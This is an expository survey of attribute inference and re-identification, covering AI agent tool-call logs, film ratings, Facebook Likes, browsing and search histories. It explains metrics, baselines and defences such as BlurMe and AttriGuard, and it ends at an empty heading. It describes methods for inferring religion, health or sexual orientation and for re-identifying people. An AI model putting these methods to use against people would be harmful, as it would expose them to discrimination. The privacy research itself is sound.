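# Inferring sensitive user attributes from the logs of AI assistants

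## Attribute inference and how its success is measured

Attribute inference means using data about a person to predict a fact they have not stated, such as their age, gender, income or religion. An attribute is sensitive if its exposure can lead to discrimination or harm, as with health, religion, sexual orientation or political opinion. Researchers have worked on such predictions for about two decades, often using behavioural traces, which are records of what someone did, such as the films they rated, pages they visited or apps they opened. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) reviewed 327 studies that predicted attributes from digital traces, including public posts. Of these, 241 covered gender and 157 covered age. Only nine covered health, eight religion and seven sexual orientation, so there is least evidence about some of the attributes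 whose exposure can do the most damage.

AI assistants have added a new kind of record, the assistant log, which is whatever the assistant's operator, or a service the assistant calls, stores about its use. Much of it is conversation. Some assistants also work as agents, carrying out a task in several steps by using outside software. Each request an agent sends to such software, such as a map or a calendar, is a tool call, and it is also logged.

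### One task and the lines it leaves

Suppose a user asks an agent to plan a Friday in Vienna. The user wants a halal lunch, routes without stairs, and no plans during two slots already blocked in the calendar. The user writes nothing about religion or health. The agent makes six calls.

| Tool | Arguments sent | Result returned | What an observer might guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 13 November 2026 | Busy 11:45–12:45 and 16:20–16:40, titles hidden | Friday prayer and sunset prayer, or a meeting and a phone call |
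| Weather | Vienna, 13 November | 6 °C, rain | A day in Vienna |
| Place search | "halal lunch", city centre | Eight restaurants, two of them vegetarian | A Muslim user, a Muslim companion, or a taste for the food |
| Transit | Hotel to restaurant, arrive 13:00, step-free | Low-floor tram, 14 minutes | A wheelchair, a bad knee, a pram; also the hotel's address |
| Transit | Museum to hotel, arrive 16:10, step-free | Underground with lift, 19 minutes | The same need again, and a deadline close to sunset |
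| Museum tickets | Two adults, one child under three | Available | A family with a small child |

None of these lines mentions a religion or an illness. The two busy slots prove nothing on their own, but together with the restaurant search they make it reasonable to guess that the user is Muslim. The step-free routes suggest a mobility problem, but the museum tickets weaken that guess because a pram would explain the routes just as well. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar case, in which travel times and modes of transport hint at religion and health.

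The table's second column holds the arguments, the values that an agent sends with a call, which contain the user's constraints more or less directly. The third column holds the returned results, which are more ambiguous. Duan and colleagues point out that a result can confirm what the arguments suggest but can also contain alternatives that do not describe the user, like the two vegetarian restaurants. Everything else is metadata, which shows which tools were called, when, in what order and how much data was exchanged. Someone with only the metadata of this task would see a calendar, a weather service, a place search, two transit requests and a museum, all within a minute or so, which suggests a day out but could fit almost any user.

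Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. MCP's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), put downloads of the main software kits at close to half a billion a month in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*. Under the standard's rules for calls (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), the agent's software sends a tool server a short message with the tool's name and the arguments, and the server replies with text, images or structured data. The message need not contain any of the user's conversation.

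Since July 2026 the protocol has had no sessions of its own, so a server can't automatically tell which calls belong together. It can still connect them by requiring a login or by giving the agent a reference, such as a shopping basket number, which the agent sends back with every later call. Joining records from different sessions or services that belong to the same person is called linking, and it considerably affects how much an observer can infer.

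### Inference, disclosure and re-identification

*Inference Attacks*, a survey by Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), considers a person whose data consist of two public attributes and one private one. It defines attribute inference as the attempt to work out the private attribute from the public ones and any related material available. The survey also cautions that researchers use the names of such attacks loosely. This section is not about membership inference, which is the attempt to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data, or property inference, which usually concerns a whole training set, for instance its ratio of men to women.

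Self-disclosure differs from inference. A user who writes "as a single mother" has stated her gender and family situation, so a reader of the log doesn't need to infer them. The two are hard to separate in an experiment because chat histories are full of such remarks, and a study that leaves them in measures reading comprehension as much as inference. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, therefore had a language model filter out messages with explicit demographic statements before they tested what could be inferred from the rest. Any such statement that the filter misses inflates the score.

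Re-identification means finding out who a nameless record is about. An observer can infer that the Vienna traveller is probably Muslim without learning the traveller's name, or match a record to a name without inferring any attributes. But inferring attributes can lead to re-identification. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) cites an older finding that location, gender and date of birth are enough to single out about half of the US population. An observer who infers some of these from nameless text can look for the person in a public register, such as a voter roll, and then link everything else in the text to that person.

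### Two ways to make the guess

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) write the guess as a formula. If *v* is what the observer knows about a person and *t* is a possible value of the attribute, the observer picks the *t* with the largest Pr[*t* | *v*], the probability of *t* given *v*. The practical difficulty is finding a source for these probabilities.

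The older method is to train a classifier. Researchers collect records from people whose attributes they already know, turn each record into numbers (how often this site, how many minutes in that app), and use a program to find the combination of numbers that best separates, say, women from men. They then test it on people whose records were not used in training. The classifier can use patterns that no human would notice or could explain. For example, in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on packet counts and data volumes in short slices of time, and used it to recognise which agent someone was using. The method requires somebody to gather labelled data, and a classifier fitted to one population may do badly on another.

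A language model can infer attributes without labelled examples. The observer pastes in the record, names the attributes and asks for a guess, and the model answers from what it learned in training. This makes inference easy even for an observer with no special skills. Staab and colleagues give the example of a forum user who complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the user in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make that manoeuvre. But a model's general knowledge includes stereotypes, and Zaman and Garimella found that the model they studied relied on several. A classifier trained on labelled examples can also pick up bias from them, but the researcher can at least inspect those examples.

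### Who sees what

The platform that runs the assistant has access to the most data. It can hold the conversation and all six calls with their results, and it can link them to everything else under the same account. Duan and colleagues call a party that can observe a whole task a global observer. They also apply the term to a central gateway, a relay that an organisation may place between its agents and their tools, which receives the calls but not the conversation.

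A tool server receives only the calls sent to it. In the Vienna case, the transit service has the hotel's address and two requests for step-free routes, but not the restaurant search or the calendar. The museum has a reference to a small child but no information about the routes. If one company runs several of these services, it has the data from all of them.

Network operators, such as an internet provider or an employer's IT department, carry the traffic, but encryption hides its content from them. What they can still see depends on where the agent runs. When it runs on the user's own machine, the operator sees which addresses it contacts and when. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*. When the agent runs in a company's data centre, the user's provider sees only a single encrypted connection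 and the sizes and timing of its packets, which Zhang and colleagues used. A gateway that decrypts traffic can see more. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) puts tool names in a header, a label outside the body of the message, and lets a server's developers have chosen arguments copied there too. The specification advises against doing this with personal data, because intermediaries can read headers.

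The last group is people and organizations that receive a log later. Zaman and Garimella mention researchers, public datasets and advertising, as well as court orders that require logs to be kept. Later recipients often get a version with names and places removed, and they can study it for as long as they like.

### Accuracy, F1, AUC and top-3

Accuracy, the share of guesses that are right, is the easiest measure to understand. It is also the easiest to misread because it depends heavily on how common each answer is.

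Precision is the share of people flagged by a classifier as having an attribute who actually have it. Recall is the share of people with the attribute whom the classifier flags. A classifier that flags everyone has perfect recall but poor precision. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either one is low. For attributes with several values, researchers often compute F1 for each value and average the results, weighted by how many people have each value. This weighted F1 can be high even when the classifier fails completely on a small group.

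Many classifiers give each person a score instead of a yes or no. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on how rare the attribute is, so it is convenient for comparing studies but can mislead readers about how likely a flagged person is to have the attribute.

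Top-3 accuracy counts a prediction as right if the correct answer is among the classifier's top three guesses. Zhang and colleagues used it for occupation, which they divided into 12 groups. Three random picks would include the right group a quarter of the time, compared with one time in 12 for a single pick, so a top-3 score looks better than ordinary accuracy for the same classifier.

### A rare attribute

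Suppose 2% of users have a health condition, and a classifier is right for 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who do not. Among 10,000 users, the result looks like this:

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged users have the condition, a precision of about 16%. The classifier makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but the healthy group is 49 times larger, so false flags outnumber correct ones. The accuracy is 90% and the AUC, computed from the flags alone, is 0.90, but the F1 for the condition is only 0.26. In a test sample where half the people had the condition, the precision would be 90%, so precision from a balanced sample does not carry over to the general population.

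The flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that a user has the condition from 2% to 16%. That may be enough for an advertiser, but an insurer who treated every flag as correct would be wrong about 980 people.

### The prior baseline

A program that labels all 10,000 users as not having the attribute, without reading any records, is right 98% of the time. It is eight points more accurate than the classifier above, but it identifies none of the users who have the attribute. The prior baseline is the score that an observer can reach from general knowledge of the population, without seeing the person's record. In the notation of Jayaraman and Evans, the observer drops *v* and picks the *t* with the largest Pr[*t*].

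A result cannot be interpreted without this baseline. An accuracy of 80% is impressive for an attribute with ten equally common values, but worthless for one where 85% of people share the same value. The baseline also depends on the measure. In Zaman and Garimella's main sample, 697 of 1,057 users were men, so answering "man" every time gives an accuracy of 66% but a weighted F1 of only 0.52. A model's F1 therefore can't be compared directly with the accuracy of a blind guess.

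Jayaraman and Evans showed how easily researchers can overlook the baseline of always guessing the most common value. They re-ran attacks that query a trained model to infer attributes of the people in its training data. In three of four tests, the baseline outperformed three of the four attacks. For race in a census dataset, it was right 78% of the time, while those three attacks were right 65%, 6% and 6% of the time. As a remedy, they proposed looking at the cases where an attacker is most confident, such as the top 100 candidates, and counting how many really have the sensitive value. This is closer to how a real observer would behave, because an observer doesn't need to guess about everyone.

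Baselines also differ in strength. Duan and colleagues gave a language model only the list of attributes, with no tool calls, and made it guess all of them. It got 17.97% right, against 26.25% with the log of one task. The second figure would be hard to interpret without the first, especially because it averages over 17 attributes that range from sex, with two possible values, to phone number. But a model guessing without a log has to rely on its assumptions about the population. Always guessing each attribute's most common value in the actual sample would, on average, do at least as well and possibly better, so a gain over the model's blind guess may overstate what the log contributed.

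The gap between a score and its baseline measures how much the log adds to a guess, which differs somewhat from how exposed a person is. If nearly everyone in a town shares a religion, an observer will guess it correctly for most residents, and the log adds almost nothing. Jayaraman and Evans accept that inference from population statistics can be a privacy risk in its own right. They separate it from the risk that comes from a person's own data because removing that data eliminates only the second risk.

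## Movie ratings and Facebook Likes

A film rating is a simple record of behaviour, consisting of a person, a film and a number of stars. *BlurMe* (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) showed that a recommender system, which suggests what to watch next, can infer a user's gender from ratings alone if a fairly small number of other users have stated theirs. Companies want this information to target advertisements and make suggestions to new users, but people who care about privacy often leave it out of their profiles. Researchers have also used film ratings to re-identify anonymous users, most famously in data released by Netflix, but *BlurMe* deals only with gender.

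### From ratings to a guess

Weinsberg and colleagues used ratings from two film sites, Flixster and MovieLens. The MovieLens 1M dataset, which most later work also uses, contains about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. There were 4,331 men and 1,709 women, so an observer who always guesses "man" is right 72% of the time.

Each user becomes a row of 3,706 numbers, one for each film in a fixed order. Each number is the user's rating from 1 to 5, or 0 if the user has not rated that film. More than 95% of the numbers are zeros.

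Logistic regression, one of the four classifiers tested, gives every film a weight. It multiplies each of a user's ratings by the film's weight and adds the results to a starting value. The total *L* is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the user is a woman. Solving for *p* gives *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)). Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the users whose gender is known.

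Here is an example with four films and invented weights:

| Film | Weight per star | User's rating | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting value) | | | −0.9 |
| *Sense and Sensibility* | +0.25 | 4 | +1.0 |
| *Dirty Dancing* | +0.20 | 5 | +1.0 |
| *Terminator 2* | −0.20 | 3 | −0.6 |
| *Godzilla* | −0.30 | 0 (not rated) | 0 |
| Total | | | +0.5 |

The starting value alone gives a 29% probability that the user is a woman, about the share of women in MovieLens. The ratings raise it to 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%, so the classifier predicts "woman".

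The table also shows that the method treats a bad rating as a weak version of a good one, because it codes an unseen film as zero. If the user had given *Terminator 2* one star, the rating would still have lowered the log-odds by 0.2. This matters little, because most of the information is in which films people watch. Strucks (2019), in *Protecting Implicit Sensitive Information from Inference Attacks*, replaced every MovieLens rating with a 1, so that the classifier had only the list of films each user had rated. The AUC was 0.81, the same as with the original ratings.

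### How good the guesses were

Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019) re-implemented BlurMe in *BlurM(or)e* and compared their scores with the published ones. The original logistic regression had an AUC of 0.85 and an accuracy of 80.2%, about eight points better than always guessing "man". The re-implementation had an AUC of 0.81 and an accuracy of 76%, or 81% when they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They also cite a 2019 deep-learning model that reached 82%, only about two points above the original result from seven years earlier.

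Information about a user's gender is spread across many films. With 20 randomly chosen ratings per user, Strucks got an AUC of 0.69. With 200 it was 0.80, and further ratings hardly helped. Strucks then picked the 76 films whose average rating differed most clearly between men and women. A classifier given only those films had an AUC of 0.80, but one given only the other films still had 0.79. Even a simple count of how many films of each genre a user had rated gave 0.80. Users therefore can't hide their gender by leaving out a few revealing titles.

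### When the recommender picks the questions

Recommenders often ask new users to rate a few films before making suggestions. *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013) shows how a dishonest recommender could choose those films to learn a user's private attribute as quickly as possible.

Their method builds on matrix factorisation, a common way to predict ratings. It describes each user *i* by a short vector *u*ᵢ and each film *j* by a vector *v*ⱼ, here with 20 numbers each, and predicts a rating from how well the two match. Bhagat and colleagues added a term for the user's type *t*, such as male or female:

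*r*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ + *z*ⱼₜ + noise

The term *z*ⱼₜ is the part of a film's rating that depends on the user's type. The system learns the film vectors and the *z* terms from users who have disclosed their type. For a new user, it calculates how probable the answers so far would be from a woman and from a man, and picks the likelier type. To choose the next question, it calculates, for each remaining film, the chance of still being wrong after the user answers, averaged over the possible answers. It asks about the film with the lowest average, and stops once it is confident enough. A simpler version asks about films in order of the gap between the two types' *z* terms, and did nearly as well on some datasets.

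They tested the method on MovieLens, Flixster, and a dataset of 992 Americans' ratings of 50 television shows, which included each person's gender and party. After ten questions, the method was between 3% and 20% more accurate than the alternatives, depending on the dataset. After 20, its accuracy was reasonably close to that of a classifier given a person's complete history. With complete histories, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.87 for gender and 0.91 for age group on MovieLens, and 0.78 for party on the television data. The questions the method chose were nearly as useful for predicting ratings as randomly chosen ones, so poor suggestions would not reveal that the recommender was inferring these attributes.

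This was a simulation on existing data, in which the system could only ask about films the person had already rated. Real users would often answer that they had not seen the film. Strucks's results suggest that this answer would also be informative, but the method uses only the ratings people give. That may be why its AUC for gender on Flixster was only 0.65 with complete histories, compared with 0.86 for logistic regression.

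### Facebook Likes

Most people have other attributes that they want to hide more than their gender. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tried to infer religion, politics, sexual orientation and drug use, among other things, from Facebook Likes. At the time, anyone could see a user's Likes by default.

The participants were 58,466 American volunteers, with an average of 170 Likes each, who had installed myPersonality, a Facebook app offering psychological tests. The researchers built a table with a row for every user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, with 1 where the user had clicked Like and 0 elsewhere. They used singular-value decomposition, which finds groups of columns that tend to go together, to reduce the 55,814 columns to 100 components. A user's 100 values roughly measure how strongly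 that person's Likes match each component. For attributes with few labelled users, the researchers kept only 30 components. They fitted a logistic regression for each yes-or-no attribute and tested it on users left out of the fitting.

| Attribute | AUC | Users with a label | How common it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American or white | 0.95 | 7,000 | 14% African American, 73% white |
| Gender | 0.93 | 57,505 | 62% women |
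| Gay or straight (men) | 0.88 | Not stated | 4.3% gay |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | 9,752 | 65% liberal |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | 18,833 | 10% Muslim |
| Gay or straight (women) | 0.75 | Not stated | 2.4% gay |
| Single or in a relationship | 0.65–0.73 | 46,027 | 49% single |
| Smokes | 0.65–0.73 | 1,211 | 30% |
| Drinks alcohol | 0.65–0.73 | 1,196 | 50% |
| Takes drugs | 0.65–0.73 | 856 | 21% |
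| Parents together until user was 21 | 0.60 | 766 | 56% |

For age, the correlation between the predicted and true values was 0.75.

Kosinski and colleagues wrote that their model told gay men from straight men "in 88% of cases". That figure is an AUC, not the share of individual men the model would classify correctly. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 allows a cut-off that classifies about 80% of each group correctly. Among 10,000 men like those in the sample, this cut-off would flag 344 of the 430 gay men and 1,914 of the 9,570 straight men, so about 15% of the flagged men would be gay. The groups were also uneven for religion, where calling everyone Christian would have been right 90% of the time.

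The predictions depended little on Likes that explicitly revealed an attribute. For example, fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page. Most of the evidence came from popular pages such as Britney Spears or *Desperate Housewives*, each only weakly informative on its own. A single random Like predicted gender better than chance, and additional Likes improved accuracy by progressively less.

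### Attributes inside the recommender

A recommender turns each user's ratings or clicks into a vector, also called an embedding, much like the 100 components in the Likes study. Kosinski and colleagues made their predictions from those components alone, so compressing 55,814 columns to 100 had kept information about the attributes. A film recommender's vectors have to capture taste well enough to predict ratings. If taste differs between men and women, the vectors will contain information about gender even if nobody gave it to the system. A company that deletes old ratings but keeps the vectors can probably still infer gender.

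The suggestions also contain information about private attributes, since the system computes them from the same vectors. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which attackers accurately inferred private attributes from a model's parameters or its recommendations. Strucks's result with genre counts makes inference from recommendations plausible, because a list of suggestions shows a person's favourite genres fairly directly.

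### Misleading ratings

BlurMe also proposes a defence of the same name. It uses the classifier's weights to list films typical of women and films typical of men, then adds fake ratings to each user's profile for films on the other gender's list. Each fake rating is either the film's average rating or the rating the recommender predicts for that user. In the four-film example, a fake three-star rating for *Godzilla* would lower the log-odds from +0.5 to −0.4 and the probability of "woman" from 62% to 40%. An agent can similarly send decoy queries to hide its real searches.

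The strongest version, called greedy, always adds the most one-sided films first. Strucks and colleagues tested it again, along with a variant of their own, BlurM(or)e. In each case, the attacker's classifier had learned from unaltered profiles. The figures are its accuracy, by the number of fake ratings as a share of the user's real ones:

| Defence | None | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
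| BlurMe, original scores | 80.2% | 57.7% | 17.3% | 2.5% |
| BlurMe, re-implemented | 76% | 54% | 15% | 2% |
| BlurMe, ratings rescaled to 0–1 | 81% | 78% | 74% | 70% |
| BlurM(or)e | 76% | 64% | 36% | 19% |

Weinsberg and colleagues counted the 2.5% accuracy as a success, but Strucks and colleagues point out that a classifier that is almost always wrong is as useful as one that is almost always right. An attacker who knows that someone has used BlurMe can reverse every guess and be right 97.5% of the time. The attacker could easily detect its use, because the greedy version adds the same few films to thousands of profiles. The number of ratings for *Persuasion*, for example, rose about tenfold.

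BlurM(or)e stops adding fake ratings to a film once its number of ratings has doubled, and removes some ratings from very active users to keep the total steady. This makes the fake ratings harder to notice, but with 10% extra ratings, an attacker who did notice them could reverse the gender guesses and be right 81% of the time. Adding only 5% protects people better by this measure, because the guesses would be right 36% of the time, or 64% if reversed, and both are worse than always guessing "man".

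The rescaled row is a further reason for doubt. Dividing the ratings by five doesn't change their meaning, yet BlurMe then reduced the classifier's performance far less. Accuracy is a poor guide on such an unbalanced sample, where always guessing "man" is right 72% of the time, so the classifier's 70% accuracy on the rescaled ratings is weak evidence of adequate protection. Strucks and colleagues recommend reporting AUC instead.

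They found that the recommender's average error in predicting ratings fell slightly, from 0.877 to 0.839 stars, when they added 10% extra ratings. Weinsberg and colleagues had seen the same effect and thought the fuller table might explain it. A lower error doesn't mean that users would like their recommendations better. Fake ratings set to a film's average are easy to predict, so they would lower the measured error if any of them were in the test data.

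A defence can also remove real items from a user's profile. In *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (2024), removing selected items protected users' gender from inference better than the alternatives did, but it made the recommender's ranking of items slightly worse.

### AttriGuard

BlurMe has to know a user's gender to choose the right list. Jia and Gong (2018) designed *AttriGuard* to work without knowing the user's true attribute, and so that an attacker couldn't easily reverse it. They tested whether it could protect the home city of 16,238 people who had rated apps on Google Play. Always guessing the most common of the 25 cities was right 10% of the time. Without a defence, the best attack was right 44% of the time.

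AttriGuard runs on the user's side, for example as a browser extension, and has its own classifier for guessing cities. For each of the 25 cities, it looks for the smallest set of rating changes that would make this classifier predict that city. It then picks one of these sets at random and applies it. The probabilities roughly follow each city's share of the population, but smaller sets are more likely to be picked, which keeps the average number of changed ratings within a limit. Reversing the guess no longer helps the attacker, because the city that the attacker's classifier predicts was chosen partly at random.

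The attacker will normally have a different classifier from the defender, so the defence works only if changes that fool the defender's classifier also fool the attacker's. In the tests, the changes mostly fooled both. With three or four ratings changed per user, several attacks were less accurate than always guessing the most common city. Even when the two classifiers were trained on entirely different users, the accuracy of the attack that Jia and Gong tested stayed below 15%.

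Jia and Gong also measured the effect on recommendations by hiding five of each user's apps and counting how many of them appeared among the top suggestions. At the same level of protection, AttriGuard reduced that number less than BlurMe did. But the average user had rated only 23 apps, so four changes is a lot. Jia and Gong tried one way of detecting and removing the fake ratings. It did not defeat AttriGuard, but they acknowledge that a better one might. They also assumed that users publish their ratings once, and someone who watches a profile grow over months could learn more.

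### RAID

RAID protects the recommender's internal vectors and does not change the ratings. Feng and colleagues reason that if the vectors of men and women have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing. During training, RAID calculates a central distribution between those of the groups and moves each group's vectors towards it. It measures the gap between two distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much of one you would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other.

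Many earlier defences altered the vectors after training, when the original ratings were no longer available to check the effect on recommendations. RAID works during training, so it can keep optimising the recommendations too. It also limits how much the central distribution can harm them. Feng and colleagues report that RAID outperformed existing methods on four datasets.

RAID helps against someone who steals or buys the vectors, but it can't protect users from the company that runs the recommender, because that company still has all the ratings. The company also has to know the attributes of enough users to calculate the groups' distributions, and it needs a separate objective for each attribute it wants to hide.

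### Doubts and later evidence

None of the samples represents the general population. MovieLens 1M is 72% male, and the people in the Likes study were on average 25.6 years old and had chosen to install an app for psychological tests. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) partly addressed this in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* by recruiting 2,623 Americans whose incomes matched the national distribution. Likes and status updates predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43 and improved predictions that already used demographic information. So the signal does not come only from unusual samples, although a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in income.

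*Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises two later meta-analyses on personality. One found average correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between digital traces and the five main personality traits, and the other found about 0.3 overall. Kosinski and colleagues had reported 0.40 for extraversion, which is at the top of this range, and 0.43 for openness, which is somewhat above it.

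Researchers still use MovieLens 1M, although its users joined the site in 2000, before streaming. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025) tested it together with ratings from Yahoo and found that preferences in both matched common stereotypes about what men and women watch. If so, an observer could make reasonable guesses about users' gender from stereotypes alone, without data on users whose gender is known. Other kinds of items may reveal less, since *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* found gender much harder to infer from a music dataset than from MovieLens.

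The attributes were also simpler than in real life. MovieLens records only two genders, and Bhagat and colleagues divided its users' ages at 35. The religion test in the Likes study included only Christians and Muslims, so the model could not classify an atheist or a Hindu correctly. No one checked whether the labels for sexual orientation were right for people who keep it private. The labels came from a profile field in which users said whom they were interested in, so the model learned from people who were open about it. Men who conceal that they are gay may also be careful about what they Like, so the model's AUC for them could be lower than the reported 0.88.

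### What made these inferences possible

All these experiments used a fixed catalogue. Every user's row had the same columns, so a weight the classifier learned for *Dirty Dancing* from one person applied to everyone else who had rated it.

Each item also had many users. On average, a film in MovieLens 1M has about 270 ratings, and a page in the Likes study had about 180 Likes. If an item has only two or three users, a classifier can't tell a real difference between men and women from chance. Bhagat and colleagues dropped films with fewer than 20 ratings, and Jia and Gong kept only popular apps.

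Both studies also required labels, meaning the known attributes of some users. Weinsberg and colleagues needed users who had stated their gender, and Kosinski and colleagues took most of their labels from Facebook profiles and surveys. They had drug-use labels for only 856 people, and the prediction score for that attribute was among the lower ones.

Lastly, users decided for themselves whether to press play or click Like, although recommenders influenced what they watched. Strucks cites an estimate that 75% of viewing on Netflix follows from recommendations. An agent, by contrast, may choose the restaurant or the museum itself, so its log is partly a record of how the software tends to choose.

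## Browsing and search histories

New web pages appear every day and most have few readers, so a classifier can't learn a separate weight for each page as it can for each film. *Demographic Prediction Based on User's Browsing Behavior* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2007) instead estimates what kind of people read each page, then uses those estimates to guess a user's gender and age from the pages they opened.

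The study used one week of clicks on a large website in 2006. It included only users who had stated their age and gender and had clicked on at least ten pages, which left 189,480 users and 223,786 pages. Half the users formed the training set and the other half formed the test set.

### From readers to pages and back

For each page with at least ten readers whose gender was known, Hu and colleagues first calculated the share who were women. They then trained a program to predict this share from a page's words and topic, so that it could also estimate the readership of pages that none of these users had opened. The topics had to be fairly narrow because health pages, for example, had mostly female readers, but pages on men's health had mostly male ones.

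The makeup of each page's readership can then be used to infer the attributes of new users. Suppose half of a site's visitors are women, and someone opens four pages whose readers are 60%, 60%, 60% and 40% female. Each page multiplies the odds that the user is a woman by its ratio of female to male readers, so the odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.67 = 2.25, a probability of 69%, compared with at most 60% from any single page.

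This calculation treats every click as independent evidence, which can make it overconfident. Ten reports on the same football match, each with 60% male readers, would give a 98% probability that the reader is a man, although they reflect only one interest.

Most users had clicked on fewer than 30 pages, and the guesses for them were poor. Hu and colleagues therefore used singular-value decomposition, the method from the Facebook Likes study, to find the ten users whose clicks were most similar to each user's. They then moved each user's estimate towards the estimates for those ten. They adjusted the estimates for pages in the same way, and repeated the process until the estimates stabilised. This raised the average F1 from 0.70 to 0.80 for gender and from 0.46 to 0.60 for five age groups.

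The final scores correspond to an accuracy of about 80% for gender and 59% for age. Always guessing the most common group would give 55% and 31%. The method often confused neighbouring age groups, such as teenagers and people aged 18 to 24. Hu and colleagues seem to have chosen some of the method's settings based on how well they worked on the test users, which would slightly inflate the scores.

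### A year of browsing across the web

*Who Does What on the Web* (Goel, Hofman and Sirer, 2012) used a much fuller record. The audience-measurement company Nielsen had logged all the browsing of about 250,000 Americans between June 2009 and May 2010. The panel roughly represented US internet users, and its median member viewed 5,100 pages.

The researchers ignored what was on the pages. As in the Likes study, each person became a row of ones and zeros, here showing which of the 100,000 most popular sites they had visited during the year. A linear support vector machine, which finds the weights that separate two groups by the widest margin, then predicted five attributes:

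| Attribute | Groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Race | White or non-white | 82% |
| Age | Over or under 25 | 80% |
| Sex | Female or male | 76% |
| Education | College or no college | 70% |
| Household income | Over or under $50,000 | 68% |

The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.85. About 57% of the panel were women, and about 76% were in the older age group. The classifier's accuracy was 19 percentage points higher than always guessing "woman" for sex, but only four points higher than always guessing the older group for age.

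Visits to some sites were strong evidence of a user's attributes. For example, visits to the cosmetics company Lancôme suggested a woman, and visits to the sports network ESPN suggested a man. But few people visited any one of these sites, so the classifier also relied on weak evidence from many popular ones. It performed better on the half of the panel for whom its predictions were most confident, with an AUC of about 0.9 for sex, race and age and about 0.8 for education and income.

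Neither team tried to predict health, religion or sexual orientation, but Goel and colleagues found that people with postgraduate degrees viewed more than three times as many health pages as those who had not finished high school. Anyone who inferred illness from visits to health sites would therefore partly be measuring education.

### Search queries and the AOL release

The words people type into search engines often include names, places and symptoms. In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million queries made by some 650,000 users over three months, for researchers to study. AOL had replaced each user name with a number, but all of a user's queries still carried the same number.

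Within days, the *New York Times* reporters Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller had identified user 4417749. The user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, a small town in Georgia, homes sold in one nearby housing development, and several people with the surname Arnold. These searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that they were hers. No single query identified her, but few people would have made all of them. AOL withdrew the file, but others had already copied it.

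Arnold's queries also mentioned numb fingers, hand tremors and bipolar disorder. She told the reporters that she often looked up medical conditions for friends. The reporters had identified the right person, but anyone who inferred her health from the same log could easily have been wrong.

Researchers soon showed that programs could make such inferences at scale. According to Goel and colleagues, Jones, Kumar and others found in 2007 that queries were highly predictive of sex, age, location and identity. Microsoft had already demonstrated a tool that estimated the age and gender of people who searched for a given phrase. KDnuggets reported in *Microsoft Adlab Demo* (2006) that the tool predicted 54% men and 46% women for "data mining", so one such query would hardly help anyone guess the searcher's gender.

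The same words can also mean different things to different people. Goel and colleagues mention work by Weber and others in which American women who searched for "wagner" most likely meant the composer, while men most likely meant a maker of paint sprayers. In such a case, the result a person clicks on would reveal more than the query.

### How a few ordinary facts identify someone

Arnold's log contained her surname and town, but a record can identify its owner without such clues. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed this with the film ratings of 500,000 Netflix subscribers, which the company had published without names for a competition to improve its recommendations.

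Their method assumes that the observer already knows a few of the films someone has rated, perhaps from a conversation or a public review. A program scores every record in the dataset by how well it fits what the observer knows. If one record fits well enough, the program reports it as the match. It can also report that there is no match, since the person may not be in the dataset, which covered only about an eighth of Netflix's subscribers.

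Narayanan and Shmatikov matched anonymized Netflix records to reviews that known users had posted on the Internet Movie Database, and the records revealed those users' apparent political preferences. Between two and eight ratings were enough to identify a subscriber's record, even if the observer had the dates wrong by up to 14 days and some of the ratings completely wrong.

The method works because such records are sparse. Each person has rated only a tiny fraction of all films, and for the vast majority of subscribers, no other record in the dataset was similar. Narayanan and Shmatikov's retrospective, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* (2019), expresses this in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. It takes 33 bits to single out one person in the world. A fact true of one person in 300 provides log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, so four independent facts would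 be enough. Real habits overlap (people who read one chess site often read another), so in practice an observer needs more facts.

Blurring a few details in a browsing history gives little protection. A hospital could make its records safer by replacing birth dates with birth years, but a browsing history contains hundreds or thousands of entries, and any handful of them might identify the person.

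### Unique histories and recognisable ones

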